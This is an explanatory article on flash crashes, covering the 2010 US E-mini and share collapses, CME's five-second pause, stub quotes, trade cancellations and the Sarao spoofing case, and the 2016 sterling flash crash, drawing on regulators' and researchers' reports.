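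The price fell 12.75 points in about half a second on the sale of 1,100 contracts. It fell the last six points in five milliseconds, on the sale of about 400 contracts. Over the four days that Kirilenko and colleagues studied, an average of about 500 contracts were waiting at the best price alone, so a sale of 400 on an ordinary afternoon might not have moved the price at all.

To keep stop-loss orders from selling at absurd prices, CME already barred each one from selling more than three points below the price that triggered it. But a limit on each order does little to stop a chain of orders, because each sale can stay within its limit and still trigger the next. This could happen as the price went from 1,062 to 1,059 and then to 1,056.

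### The five-second pause

CME's Stop Logic, which automatically pauses trading when stop-loss orders trigger one another, ended the cascade of selling. In the E-mini, a move of six index points, or about half a percent, triggered a five-second pause. Traders could enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but new orders had to specify a price. Trading then restarted with the same kind of auction that opens the market each day, so the first new price reflected all the orders collected during the pause.

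The pause began at 2:45:28. The E-mini reopened five seconds later at 1,056.75, three ticks above its low, and rose to 1,097 over the next three minutes. CME cancelled no E-mini trades, so losses from selling at the bottom were final. A trader whose stop-loss order sold one contract at 1,056 lost $2,050 compared with selling three minutes later.

The market-wide halts were not triggered because the Dow Jones index fell by just under 10%, and at that time of day only a 20% fall would have stopped the whole market. CME's Stop Logic acted on the size of the move alone, so nobody at CME had to make a decision. The last six points of the fall took less time than a person needs to read a price, so any response that waited for human judgment would have come after many more stop-loss orders had executed.

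### Whether the pause turned the market

In its reply to the regulators' report, CME Group (2010) credited the pause, without qualification, with "ultimately leading to the market rally". The exchange had an interest in this conclusion because it was defending its conduct on the day and recommending that other exchanges adopt similar safeguards. Kirilenko and colleagues also favored more frequent use of short pauses, arguing that a pause followed by an auction makes traders supply liquidity together instead of racing to sell ahead of one another.

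Donohue pointed out that individual shares, which had no such pause, kept falling for minutes after the E-mini turned. This is a weak comparison, because many shares were already much harder to trade than the E-mini. SPY is a better comparison because it follows the same index as the E-mini. It had no five-second pause either, yet according to Donohue's own statement it turned at about the same moment as the E-mini.

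CME could answer that SPY turned because the futures did. According to the official report, the E-mini recovered first and SPY followed, as SPY does in normal conditions. Aldrich and colleagues measured how orders for SPY on Nasdaq responded to changes in the E-mini price. Before the pause, orders responded within 7 or 8 milliseconds, but in the eight minutes after it, the researchers found no response. If the connection had failed, it is harder to argue that SPY simply followed the futures up. However, their test was designed to detect fast, repeated reactions, and it would miss a trader who saw the futures stop falling and bought SPY two seconds later.

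Trading records show that fundamental sellers sold about 6,200 contracts a minute net during the fall, while fundamental buyers bought about 3,700. During the 22-minute recovery, both figures averaged about 4,900. Some of the new buyers would surely have come without a pause, since the E-mini was 5% cheaper than 15 minutes earlier. The pause gave their orders five seconds to arrive before more stop-loss orders could execute.

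Aldrich and colleagues suggested another possible reason for the recovery. Reports of SPY trades on the public price feed had been increasingly delayed since the crash began. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the feed began labelling these trades as late, and the recovery started just afterwards. Traders who had stopped buying because they distrusted their data may then have returned. The researchers called this idea preliminary and allowed that the pause may have been necessary but not sufficient for the recovery.

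CME's narrower claim, that the pause prevented further stop-loss sales, is sound. The trades at 1,056 were about to trigger those sales when there were almost no buyers. The claim that the pause produced the rally depends on a single event, and SPY, the nearest thing to a comparison, turned upward without a pause.

### The dispute over causes

The CFTC and SEC staff blamed a large, carelessly executed sale in a market that was already nervous and short of buyers. Chilton summed up their report by saying that "there was no one culprit". Very large sales have also accompanied market falls that involved no trading algorithm. Kyle and Obizhaeva list examples, including the fall in January 2008, when the French bank Société Générale sold off a rogue trader's positions.

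The timing of the sales is hard to reconcile with this account. The program had been selling for about ten minutes before the steep fall began, and it sold nearly three times as fast during the recovery. A reasonable reply is that the effect of a sale depends on how many buyers are left, and that the earlier selling had used up most of them by 2:45. But this reply attributes much of the fall to the shortage of buyers rather than to the order.

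Nanex, the data firm that later analyzed Knight's trades, defended the seller, arguing that its program never accepted a buyer's price and only posted offers for others to take. Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen, two finance scholars who obtained the seller's trading data, found that half of its orders were market orders, which do accept buyers' prices.

They attribute the lack of buyers to a failure of arbitrage. When arbitrage works, someone selling E-minis in Chicago is in effect also selling to everyone who wants SPY or the underlying shares in New York. When it stops, the seller can reach only the buyers in Chicago. Menkveld (2017) reported in *Prices Vibrate Before They Crash* that prices for the same security on different exchanges drifted unusually far apart seconds before they collapsed. This happened in the E-mini and SPY and in the 31 shares of the index that crashed hardest. Yueshen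 wrote in INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash* that the shares in which arbitrage failed first were also the first to crash.

The two scholars dated the start of the failure to about 2:44:27, a minute before the low, and its end to about 2:53:33. The start time would help explain why the market absorbed the program's sales for so long and then suddenly could not. At the worst point, E-minis traded over 1% below SPY, a huge gap for two nearly identical products, but too few traders bought E-minis to close it. Aldrich and colleagues suspect that, after minutes of buying futures and selling SPY in a one-way market, the arbitrageurs had reached the position limits set by the firms that guarantee their trades.

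Waddell & Reed sold more than half of its contracts while the E-mini was cheap relative to SPY. Menkveld and Yueshen estimated that this cost the company between $98.6 million and $229.8 million, or 2.4% to 5.6% of the value of the order. The company could have cancelled the rest of the order at any time, but the program kept running.

It is unclear whether the arbitrage failure helped cause the crash. A violent fall would itself open price gaps between exchanges, and arbitrageurs might withdraw because they expected such a fall. Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, called their evidence "suggestive", which seems right. They also hoped that price gaps between exchanges could serve as a warning, which by their timing would have come about a minute before the low.

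David Easley, Marcos López de Prado and Maureen O'Hara (2011) looked for much earlier signs of trouble by measuring how lopsided buying and selling were. Their theory was that when orders run mostly one way, market makers lose money to better-informed traders and eventually withdraw. Kirilenko and colleagues report that the measure was abnormal for hours before the crash. That supports the view that the market was fragile by 2:32, but a condition that lasted for hours can't by itself explain why the price collapsed at 2:42.

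On 21 April 2015, nearly five years after the crash, the US Department of Justice brought 22 criminal charges against Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded E-minis from London. It accused him of spoofing, which means misleading other traders about supply or demand by placing orders one intends to cancel. According to Encyclopedia.pub, Sarao had placed about $200 million of sell orders shortly before the crash and changed or replaced them 19,000 times before cancelling them. The CFTC considered him "at least significantly responsible" for the imbalance of orders in the futures market. In 2016 he pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud, but the plea did not establish that he had caused the crash.

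Aldrich and colleagues tested the government's theory with the E-mini order book, recorded to the millisecond, for 34 days in 2010 and 2011. Sarao typically kept 2,400 contracts on offer between the fourth and seventh best selling prices, where nobody would buy them unless the price rose. The researchers estimated that adding that many contracts at those levels lowered the price over the next five seconds by at most 0.0135 basis points, whereas the E-mini fell about 500 basis points in the minutes before the pause. The estimated effect was statistically significant only when they included 6 May. The order book was similarly lopsided on several other days in late April and early May, but the market did not crash on those days.

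They concluded that Sarao very probably did not cause the crash, and that the regulators' original account fitted the data. They could not rule him out entirely, because other firms' programs might have watched his distant orders and stopped buying in response. An average over 34 days would not reveal such an effect.

The large sale into a thinning market is the best-supported of these explanations, and the failure of arbitrage may explain why the decline became a collapse when it did. The case that Sarao's orders caused the crash is much weaker. The debate over the cause lasted far longer than the market took to recover. According to the CFTC, the regulators' advisory committee made its recommendations in February 2011, more than four years before anyone charged Sarao and eight years before Menkveld and Yueshen's paper appeared in a journal.

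## The Flash Crash in individual shares and funds

The five-second pause on 6 May 2010 applied only to futures. When the E-mini turned upward at 2:45:28 p.m., many shares were still falling. Procter & Gamble reached its low at 2:47:15, and the consulting firm Accenture traded at one cent at 2:47:54. A Vanguard fund that tracks the whole US stock market had traded at $56.88 at 2:00. It fell and began to recover along with share prices, then suddenly dropped to 15 cents at 2:55:32. FOW described the trouble in shares as a second liquidity crisis, bigger and slower than the one in futures, that had mostly passed by 3:00.

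About 86% of US-listed securities never fell more than 10% below their 2:40 price, according to the CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). The other 14% fell further, and about 200 securities dropped almost to zero. The exchanges later cancelled 20,761 trades, in 326 securities, made at prices 60% or more away from those at 2:40.

### How the buyers disappeared

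Many of the firms that normally stood ready to buy shares used software that automatically paused trading when prices moved too far or too fast. According to the final staff report of September 2010, employees then decided whether to restart it by judging whether the prices were real or caused by faulty data, how much risk the firm already carried, and whether the exchanges would let its trades stand. Some firms resumed, others offered to buy only at much lower prices, and a significant number withdrew.

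Two years later, Knight Capital would have no automatic stop like these. On 6 May the stops worked as the firms intended, but each firm that stopped trading left the remaining sellers with one fewer buyer. In *Examining the Causes and Lessons of the May 6th Market Plunge* (2010), SEC head Mary Schapiro acknowledged to senators that these firms may have acted properly under the existing rules. Some market makers were formally required to keep quoting prices, but many high-frequency firms were not.

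The early trading data do not show that buyers withdrew across the market. CFTC and SEC staff found that the ten largest suppliers of liquidity at each exchange, as a group, supplied more shares than they took throughout the hour from 2:00 to 3:00, and supplied more as trading grew heavier. But the figures ignore prices, so an offer to buy at half the earlier price counts as much as an offer at the full price. They also combine all securities, so the group could have kept trading the largest shares and abandoned several hundred smaller ones without much effect on the total. The trades at one cent are better evidence that buyers had left those securities.

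### Accenture at one cent

Some market makers had to display a price to buy and a price to sell at all times. A firm that did not want to trade could comply by posting a stub quote, a price so far from the market that it never expected anyone to accept it, such as one cent to buy or $100,000 to sell. On an ordinary day, hundreds of better orders are ahead of a stub quote in the order book. But a triggered stop-loss order becomes a market order, which sells to the highest bidder at any price, so if every serious buyer has left, it sells to the market maker bidding one cent.

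Accenture traded at $41.78 at 2:00 p.m. By 2:47:47 the best bid was about $30, and seven seconds later it was one cent. Trades at one cent continued until 2:48:01, so a market order to sell 100 shares could have brought in only $1. Within the same second, other trades went through at more than $30, because sellers were still asking that much and some buyers paid it. The price fell to one cent because buy orders had run out while sell orders remained, not because traders had decided the company was worthless. It recovered within seconds.

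In May the regulators considered chains of stop-loss orders only a hypothesis. By September they had established that many stop-loss orders from small investors reached the market during these minutes.

Short sellers made about three-quarters of the cancelled trades at five cents or less. Someone who sells short at one cent can gain at most one cent a share and may have to pay $40 to buy the share back. A person looking at the price would hardly have chosen that trade, so the orders probably came from programs that sold at whatever price was available. In February, the SEC had adopted a rule restricting short sales in any share that had already fallen 10%, but firms did not have to comply until November.

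Some buy orders executed at extremely high prices. Shares in the auction house Sotheby's, which were at about $32 earlier in the afternoon, traded at $99,999.9999 at 2:57:08.

Comparing exchanges supports the idea that stub quotes made the damage worse. Nasdaq handled about 28% of all trades between 2:40 and 3:00 but 59% of the trades that were later cancelled. BATS, a rival electronic exchange, handled about 16% of all trades but only 5% of the cancelled ones. CFTC and SEC staff suggested that this might be because BATS did not renew stub quotes once someone had traded against them, though they wanted to study this further. Without a stub quote, a market order that finds no serious buyer goes unfilled, which is much better for the seller than a sale at one cent.

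### Why funds suffered most

An exchange-traded fund (ETF) holds a collection of securities, and its own shares trade throughout the day. Of the 838 ETFs on the market, 227 (27%) had trades cancelled, compared with 1.4% of all other securities. According to Schapiro, more than a quarter of ETFs briefly fell to less than half their two o'clock prices.

Arbitrage normally keeps an ETF's price close to the value of its holdings, but a firm that buys the fund and sells the holdings must know what they are worth and be able to sell them. On 6 May the prices of many shares were changing too fast to rely on, and a firm that bought a fund might have had no way to protect itself against a further fall.

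Most bond funds avoided severe declines, which is consistent with this explanation because the collapse was in shares. One large fund company told the SEC that 14 of its US share funds had traded at 15 cents or less, while its US bond funds appeared to trade at reasonable prices. The regulators were still considering other causes, including stop-loss orders from small investors and heavy selling by institutions that used ETFs to reduce their exposure to the market quickly.

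The staff also examined the decision by two exchanges in the Nasdaq group to stop sending orders to NYSE Arca, the electronic exchange where almost all ETFs had their main listing. The two exchanges stopped at 2:37 and 2:38. The rules allowed this if another exchange repeatedly took more than a second to respond, but NYSE Arca denied having had any problem that justified it. The decision may have cut some sellers off from buyers, although brokers could still send orders to NYSE Arca directly. The staff knew of no broker or other exchange that had stopped sending orders there before the main share indexes reached their lows.

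The funds' holdings were unharmed. By the close, the fund companies could value their portfolios as usual, and they told the SEC that they had noticed nothing unusual when they did. The losses fell on investors who had sold fund shares at collapsed prices, mostly between 2:40 and 3:00.

### The New York Stock Exchange's slow mode

The New York Stock Exchange had its own safeguard for individual shares. When a share's price moved far enough, the exchange switched it from automatic trading to a manual auction, so that a market maker responsible for it could look for more buyers. The exchange called the trigger prices "liquidity replenishment points", and traders said a share past one was in "slow" mode. Between 2:30 and 3:00, about 1,000 securities spent more than a second in this mode.

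Trading in the same shares continued normally elsewhere. The NYSE still displayed a price for a slowed share, but nobody could trade at that price immediately, and the rules allowed other exchanges and brokers' routers to bypass it. A program that had to sell at once would therefore send its order to another venue. If that venue had fewer buyers, the order would push the price down further than it would have on the NYSE.

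Donohue, the CME chief executive, argued that this had happened in three shares. Procter & Gamble went into slow mode at 2:45:52 and reached its low 83 seconds later. Accenture went into slow mode at 2:46:10 and first traded at one cent 104 seconds later. His third example, the manufacturer 3M, does not support him, because it went into slow mode at 2:50:36, more than four minutes after its lowest trade. Even in the first two cases, we would expect the same timing if slow mode had no effect, because a share enters it only when its price is already moving sharply.

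Others believed that slow mode had steadied prices by attracting buyers who absorbed some of the excess selling. The NYSE did not have to cancel any trades from that afternoon, but this is weak evidence that slow mode helped. An exchange that has stopped automatic trading in a share is unlikely to sell it for a cent, and the sell orders may have been filled at that price elsewhere.

The list of securities with cancelled trades gives a better test. About 83% of them did not trade on the NYSE at all, so its slow mode could not have affected them directly. Trades were cancelled in 56 of the 3,277 shares listed on the NYSE (1.7%) and in 42 of the 2,946 listed on Nasdaq (1.4%), none of which traded on the NYSE. The companies on the two exchanges differ, and the count leaves out shares such as Procter & Gamble that fell by less than 60%. Still, the difference would probably have been larger if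 slow mode had been a major cause of the collapses or a major protection against them. Slow mode may have worsened the falls in particular shares, but it cannot account for the collapse in ETFs.

All E-mini trading took place on CME's system, so a pause there stopped the whole market in that contract, whereas the NYSE could slow only its own share of the trading in Accenture.

### Cancelling the trades afterwards

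During the crash, people at trading firms had to decide whether to restart their software, and market makers in New York looked for buyers by hand. Prices had largely recovered by 3:00, but work to undo the losses of investors who sold at the bottom began only as the markets closed.

The exchanges' rules allowed them to cancel trades that were "clearly erroneous", and officials from each exchange agreed on a common standard for the day. They would cancel trades made between 2:40 and 3:00 at prices 60% or more away from the last price at or before 2:40. If that last price was $40, a sale at $15 would be cancelled, but a sale at $17 would stand.

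CFTC and SEC staff described the 60% line as relatively high. When an error affected only one or a few securities, the exchanges usually chose a line between 10% and 20%. There was some reason to set a higher line on 6 May. The whole market had fallen by more than 5% within minutes, so with a 10% line the exchanges would have cancelled some ordinary sales made as the market fell. That argument is much weaker for a sale at half the earlier price.

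When the exchanges cancelled the trades, sellers got their shares back, and by then most of the shares were again worth roughly what they had been before. The shares in the cancelled trades were worth $212.4 million at 2:40 prices. Buyers who had paid very low prices lost large gains, including market makers who had bought at their own one-cent stub quotes. The cancellations also released people who had bought at extremely high prices, and short sellers, who accounted for 42% of the cancelled trades.

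The regulators' count of trades below the 2:40 price shows how many sellers received no such help:

| Price below the 2:40 level by | Number of trades | Amount sellers received | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to 20% | 63,890 | $522 million | Stood |
| 20% to 50% | 21,554 | $125 million | Stood |
| 50% to 60% | 1,682 | $8.3 million | Stood |
| 60% or more | 14,473 | $8.3 million | Cancelled |

(The last row is smaller than the total number of cancelled trades because it leaves out trades at high prices and trades whose recorded times were unreliable.)

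The sales in the third row fell just short of the cutoff for cancellation. Those sellers received $8.3 million for shares that had been worth between $16.6 million and $20.8 million at 2:40, and they recovered none of the loss. Across the first three rows, sellers received between about $107 million and $210 million less than the 2:40 value of their shares. Some of that shortfall reflects the general fall in the market, but the upper figure is close to the value of all the shares in the cancelled trades. A 20% cutoff would have cancelled about 23,000 more of these sales, more than doubling the total.

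Procter & Gamble's share price fell to a low of $39.37, 36% below its 2:40 price of about $61.65. The exchanges would have cancelled only sales below about $24.66, so sales at the low stood. An investor who sold 100 shares at that price received about $2,200 less than they had been worth seven minutes earlier. The price was back above $60 about a minute after the low. The exchanges cancelled no trades in the 30 companies in the Dow Jones index.

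### Why the threat of cancellation keeps buyers away

A generous cancellation policy would have helped more of these sellers, but it can also discourage the buyers who might stop a fall. Suppose a share worth $40 at 2:40 has dropped to $15. A trading firm buys 1,000 shares and sells them two minutes later at $30, for a profit of $15,000. That evening the exchanges cancel the purchase, because $15 is more than 60% below the reference price, but the sale at $30 stands. The firm has now sold 1,000 shares it does not own. If it has to buy them at $40, its profit becomes a loss of $10,000.

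If the firm had paid $17, both trades would have stood and it would have made $13,000. But nobody trading at 2:47 could know the line would be 60%, because the exchanges had not yet chosen it. Judging by their usual practice, they might have cancelled even a purchase at $34. The risk of cancellation was greatest at the lowest prices, where sellers most needed buyers. In the final staff report, the regulators wrote that uncertainty about cancellations can affect firms' willingness to supply liquidity, and that many of the firms they interviewed had complained about the 60% line and how the exchanges chose it.

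Donohue complained of "significant confusion" over cancellations in the share markets. CME published in advance the range within which it would not cancel a trade, which for the E-mini was six index points either way, so a firm that bought within that range knew its purchase would stand. Fixed limits leave some sellers with bad prices, but they let a buyer work out the risk before trading. On 17 June 2010 the SEC and the share exchanges announced proposals for clearer cancellation rules.

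The SEC had approved a more immediate measure a week earlier. If a share in the S&P 500 moved 10% or more within five minutes, its listing exchange would pause trading for five minutes. Every other venue would have to do the same, so sellers could no longer avoid a pause in New York by sending their orders elsewhere. The regulators planned to extend the scheme to ETFs and more shares because the first version would have covered few of the securities that collapsed on 6 May. Only 12 of the 326 securities with cancelled trades were in the S&P 500.

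## The sterling flash crash of 7 October 2016

By 2016, US exchanges could pause trading in a share on every venue at once, but nobody could do that for the pound. Most currency trading takes place over the counter, with dealers, mainly banks, agreeing prices with customers and one another across many separate platforms. Two people can exchange pounds for dollars at different prices in the same second, and no dealer has to quote a price.

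The currency market is so large that sellers can usually find buyers. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a UK financial regulator, wrote in *New data sheds light on sterling flash crash* (2018) that more than $5 trillion of currencies changed hands every day. The pound and the dollar are one of the most heavily traded pairs. Yet a few minutes after midnight in London on 7 October 2016, sellers on a major trading platform could find almost nobody willing to buy pounds.

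### Two and a half minutes

Bank of England staff members Noss, Crowley-Reidy and Pedace, in *The 2016 Sterling Flash Episode*, reconstructed the night from orders and trades on a Thomson Reuters platform. It handles 5% to 10% of spot trading, or trading for immediate exchange, between the pound and the dollar. (The times below are British Summer Time.)

In the minute before 00:07, traders had about £60 million of orders waiting at the ten price levels closest to the market. At about 00:07:00, sell orders began to exceed buy orders, and trades followed rapidly at falling prices. By 00:07:15 the pound had lost 1.8%. Two seconds later the platform had almost no buy orders left, and for the next half minute the price jumped sharply from one trade to the next. The whole fall, estimated at nearly 10%, took around 40 seconds.

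Buy orders returned after about half a minute but soon thinned out, and shortly after 00:09 they almost disappeared again. The order book did not start to fill properly until around 00:09:30. The worst prices had passed well before then, but a company trying to sell pounds just after 00:09 faced much the same shortage of buyers as one trying at 00:07:20.

The pound fell from about $1.26 to a low of $1.15, then recovered to about $1.24 within ten minutes. It did not return to $1.26 that night. Traders had been selling it all week on fears of a "hard" British exit from the European Union, according to Fortune (2016), and it fell again once European markets opened.

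### How much of the fall the selling explains

Noss and colleagues tested whether the selling was heavy enough to cause such a fall. They used past movements in the exchange rate to estimate how far the price normally moves when sales exceed purchases by a given amount. Their method allows for the possibility that someone split a large order into many small ones. For the sales they observed, the method predicted a fall of between 1.03% and 2.87%, depending on the settings they chose.

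The 1.8% fall in the first 15 seconds is within that range, but the full fall is far outside it. The pound lost 8.8%, falling from $1.26 to $1.1491, the lowest trade that Thomson Reuters let stand. With its usual effect on the price, the selling would account for about an eighth to a third of that loss. If prices move in proportion to sales, each pound sold must have moved the price three to nine times as far as usual.

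The most likely reason is that buyers had withdrawn, since the platform had almost no buy orders left by 00:07:17. But the test measures only how far the market departed from its usual behavior and can't identify who withdrew or why. Noss and colleagues wrote that it was difficult to know how much weight to give each explanation. Their data also covered only a small part of the market, so unusually heavy selling on other platforms could account for some of the difference.

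The test also cannot distinguish one seller from many. *The October 2016 sterling flash episode* (Noss, Pedace and colleagues, 2017) described the early selling as many small orders that added up to a large volume. Either one execution algorithm splitting up a large order or hundreds of unconnected people selling at the same time would produce that pattern.

### What the dealers did

The FCA could look more closely at who had withdrawn, because European Union rules, which then applied in the UK, required firms to report their trades in currency derivatives. Almost all of these are forwards, agreements to exchange currencies at a set price on a later date. *Flash Crash in an OTC Market* (Schroeder, Allan and colleagues, 2018) compares 30,442 such trades from the 21 minutes after 00:07 with trading on the five weekdays before and after.

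According to the FCA, dealers' trading fell from about £32 million a second to £0.2 million. The cost of buying £1 million from a dealer and selling it straight back rose from about £54 to about £3,200, 60 times its normal level.

The £32 million figure is doubtful because Schroeder and colleagues put normal trading by the entire market, dealers included, at only £5.3 million a second. The two averages probably cover different sets of seconds. The size of the drop is more reliable, because their totals for each type of trader also imply a fall of about 99% in trades involving dealers.

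A more serious problem is that the normal period covers whole days, including the busiest hours in London, so some of the drop is only the difference between midnight and the afternoon. The official inquiry found that trading in the spot market was heavier than normal.

Dealers mainly reduced the size of their trades during the crash, although the FCA described them as "deserting the market". Smaller trades made it hard for a company to sell an amount like £20 million. Dealers bought pounds about 1.4 times a second, compared with 1.55 normally, and sold about 1.3 times a second, compared with 1.7.

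Dealers held back because they could no longer easily pass on the risk of holding pounds. A dealer who buys pounds from a customer normally passes on that risk by selling to another dealer. Trades between dealers normally made up 61% of the market, but during the crash they fell to 2%, and dealers could pass on only 31% of what they traded with customers. Anyone who bought pounds would probably have to keep them while the price was falling, so dealers bought only at a large discount. This caution was sensible for each firm, but it left the market with fewer buyers, as had happened in US shares in 2010.

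Other financial firms, such as hedge funds, asset managers and high-frequency traders, took part in 98% of trading by value during the crash, compared with 35% normally. Their share rose mainly because the dealers' volume had collapsed. They bought more than six times as often as usual, but in such small amounts that the total value of their purchases fell by about two-thirds. They still bought more than they sold, and much of what they bought came from companies and private individuals. The FCA concluded that their buying was not enough to stop the fall.

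Schroeder and colleagues found no support in sterling for Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara's theory that market makers withdraw after losing money to better-informed traders. Dealers' own trades had the largest lasting effect on the price, which suggests dealers were the better-informed side. This is fairly weak evidence against the theory, because the estimate for dealers was so imprecise that the true effect could have been zero.

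Trading first became difficult in the spot market, then in derivatives, which dealers price from the spot rate. Spot dealers could then no longer easily use derivatives to offset their risk, so they became more cautious too. The FCA estimated that this feedback made it 12% harder to trade in the spot market. This effect was modest, so most of the shortage of buyers must have had other causes.

### Midnight in London, morning in Asia

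Central bankers on the Markets Committee of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) carried out the official inquiry and found no single cause. Their report, *Report on sterling "flash event" released by the Markets Committee* (2017), listed several conditions that made the fall worse, beginning with the time of day.

At midnight in London it was 7 a.m. in Hong Kong and 10 a.m. in Sydney. New York had finished for the day, and most specialist sterling traders were at home. According to Noss and colleagues, some banks had left sterling trading to staff who could take less risk than their London counterparts. A trader with a low risk limit cannot buy much sterling, even after recognizing that it is far too cheap.

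The committee also found that staff on duty had less expertise in which algorithms suited the conditions, and that this appeared to have amplified the fall. An execution algorithm set up for a busy afternoon can sell far too quickly at midnight. Unless someone has written a rule to correct this, a person has to know enough to change the settings or switch the program off.

A trader selling manually may have worsened the crash. Bankers and officials involved in the UK investigation told the Financial Times anonymously that a trader at Citigroup's Tokyo desk had placed repeated sell orders as the pound fell, according to The Irish Times' *Citi trader exacerbated October sterling ‘flash crash’*. One source said the trader had "panicked", but the sources did not believe that Citi had started the fall. The bank said it had managed the situation appropriately and that its controls had worked throughout.

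Banks also sold pounds to hedge options. Suppose a bank has sold a customer the right to sell the bank £100 million at $1.20. While the pound is at $1.26, the customer may never use that right, and the bank might protect itself by selling £20 million. If the pound drops to $1.22, the customer is more likely to use it. The bank might then want to have sold £40 million in total, so it sells another £20 million into a falling market. Like a chain of stop-loss orders, this kind of hedging produces more sales the further the price falls.

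At a meeting two months later, dealers, investors and officials generally agreed that option hedging had probably exaggerated sterling's fall (Bank of England, *Foreign Exchange Joint Standing Committee*, 2016).

Customers' stop-loss orders also contributed, according to the BIS inquiry. In sterling futures, however, CFTC chairman Massad (2016) said in *Remarks of Chairman Timothy Massad before the Conference on the Evolving Structure* that they had not played a significant role. In the spot market, customers often leave these orders with a dealer, who could in principle wait a minute before selling into a market with almost no buyers. Participants at the London meeting thought that such discretion could reduce the impact of flash crashes, but that customers might stop leaving orders with a dealer who could decide not to carry them out.

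Salmon (2017), who then ran the Bank of England's markets division, said in *Market Functioning* that both human and automated traders had pulled back when the price moved unexpectedly. He contrasted this with the aftermath of the referendum on EU membership less than four months earlier, when the pound fell 11% over two trading days but the market kept working and trading volumes were exceptionally high.

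Dealers had prepared for the referendum by reducing their positions, deciding in advance how much risk to take in different scenarios, adjusting their algorithms and telling customers what to expect. Salmon suggested that the resilience of electronic markets may depend on such preparation. Comparing the referendum with 7 October can't isolate the effect of preparation, because traders also had an obvious reason for sterling's fall after the referendum and none on 7 October. Traders who know why a price has dropped can judge what it should be.

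### The pause in sterling futures

CME, whose five-second pause had interrupted the E-mini's fall in 2010, also had automatic pauses for its sterling futures. Massad said that "a couple of velocity logic pauses and a trading halt" had interrupted futures trading during the crash. Velocity logic briefly stops trading when a price moves too far too fast.

Sterling futures were only a small part of trading in the pound, so traders could keep selling in the spot market while futures were paused. But the spot market lost information, because some of its market makers are thought to use the futures price to guide their quotes.

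Suppose such a market maker normally bids just below the latest futures price, and futures trading halts with the price at $1.23. The market maker no longer knows whether the pound is worth $1.23 or $1.19, so the safe choice is to cancel the bid or lower it sharply. If several firms do this together, the next person to sell pounds gets a much worse price, which makes the remaining buyers more cautious.

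The timing is consistent with this explanation. Massad showed 15 seconds of futures trading that included most of the decline and said the pauses came afterwards. If those seconds began at about 00:07:00, futures trading stopped just as the spot price started to fall further than the selling could explain. Noss and colleagues wrote that their result "might support" the BIS inquiry's earlier suggestion that the pause had amplified the fall. The trade publication FX Markets, in *BIS finds sterling crash was due to 'confluence of factors'*, also listed the loss of data from public venues among the inquiry's explanations.

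But the timing would look about the same if the pause had done no harm. A very fast fall triggers the pause, so it will always come at about the worst moment, as the NYSE's slow mode did in 2010. Dealers were also reducing their trading for other reasons at the time. And without a pause, falling futures prices might have pulled the spot price down. Separating these possibilities would require checking whether market makers who relied on futures withdrew sooner than those who did not.

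The possible harm is still a reason to design such safeguards carefully. CME's rule could have worked as intended in its own market and left traders in the much larger spot market without a price they depended on. Nothing equivalent stopped trading across the spot market. The pound stopped falling there when buy orders returned, and the order data do not show why the people or programs behind those orders came back.

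### What started the selling

In June 2018, twenty months after the crash, the FCA wrote that there was still no precise answer to how it had begun. Several theories were circulating by the morning after the crash. Traders told Bloomberg that someone might have entered an order by mistake, known as a fat-finger error (Markets Media, *Flash Crash of the Pound Baffles Traders With Algorithms Being Blamed*, 2016). Others pointed to a news headline about the French president, François Hollande, pressing for a "hard" Brexit (BBC, *No single factor behind sterling flash crash, BIS says*). Some algorithms may trade on certain types of news, so the headline could have set off automatic selling.

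The headline can't explain the size of the fall. If the news had made the pound worth 9% less, the price would not have recovered most of that loss within ten minutes. At most, the headline explains some of the early selling, before buyers withdrew.

The BIS committee found little or no hard evidence of a fat-finger error or market abuse, but its data were too incomplete to rule out either. It also did not examine the conduct of individual banks or traders, according to The Irish Times' *What caused October's sterling flash crash?* (2017). Its failure to name a culprit is therefore weak evidence that there was none. Schroeder and colleagues saw no large derivatives trade by any single firm at 00:07, although overall trading jumped. That makes a mistaken order in derivatives less likely, but the crash began in the spot market, which their records of individual trades did not cover.

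The price-impact test makes the search for a trigger seem less important. The early selling was heavy for that time of night, but it moved the price about as much as one would expect. Selling can cause a 1.8% fall whether the seller has made a mistake or has a good reason to sell.

### The official low and the people who lost money

After the crash, the market had to agree on how far the pound had fallen. In a share or a futures contract, the exchange's own records settle this. For the pound there were several answers:

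| Source of the figure | Lowest price | Fall from $1.26 |
|---|---|---|
| Thomson Reuters, before it cancelled an outlying trade | $1.1378 | 9.7% |
| Thomson Reuters, lowest trade that stood | $1.1491 | 8.8% |
| Thomson Reuters, "Daily Market Low" | $1.1500 | 8.7% |
| Group of banks | $1.18 | 6.3% |
| Bloomberg, composite of dealers' prices | $1.1841 | 6.0% |

Some retail brokers reported lows under $1.10 and others reported lows above $1.20 (Golovtchenko, 2016, *Thomson Reuters Officially Confirms GBP/USD Lowest Spot Rate*). Thomson Reuters sets its Daily Market Low only where at least £5 million has traded within three minutes, so that a single small trade can't determine it.

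The choice of low mattered because it could decide which customers' orders a bank should have carried out. One customer might have had a stop-loss order to sell £1 million at $1.16, and another an order to buy £1 million at the same price. If the official low was $1.1491, both orders should have gone through. The first customer would have sold at $1.16 or less, and ten minutes later the pounds would have been worth $1.24 each, so the order would have cost at least $80,000. The second would have gained about the same amount. If the low was $1.18, neither order should have been carried out.

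The banks that settled on $1.18 as the low therefore had money at stake in that choice. *Sterling flash crash leads to market price confusion*, in the trade publication Risk.net, noted that their figure was more than 4% above some actual trade prices. The banks had a reasonable case, since a dealer might never have been able to trade below $1.18 and could hardly give customers a price it had not seen. But customers could not have known the rule in advance, which was also the complaint about cancelled share trades in 2010.

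Mark Carney, then governor of the Bank of England, said that systemic financial institutions had suffered no material losses. The BBC reported more broadly that traders had suffered no significant losses. Carney's statement did not cover smaller firms or customers, and some of them must have lost money if, as the inquiry found, stop-loss orders were executed during the fall. Schroeder and colleagues wrote that such orders had caused both institutional and retail investors to sell at much reduced prices, but they cited only a survey of financial advisers about the 2010 crash. That survey does not show how many people lost money on the pound or how much they lost.

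The BIS committee passed its findings to the central bankers who were drafting the FX Global Code, a set of standards for currency trading. Guy Debelle, the committee's chairman, said the drafters had taken account of lessons about how firms oversee their execution algorithms and how firms might determine the lowest price in a flash crash. In London, the dealers and investors had also discussed whether the code should give guidance on publishing these pricing rules, so that customers would know before the next crash how their bank would set the lowest price.

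## Simulated markets with language-model traders, 2026

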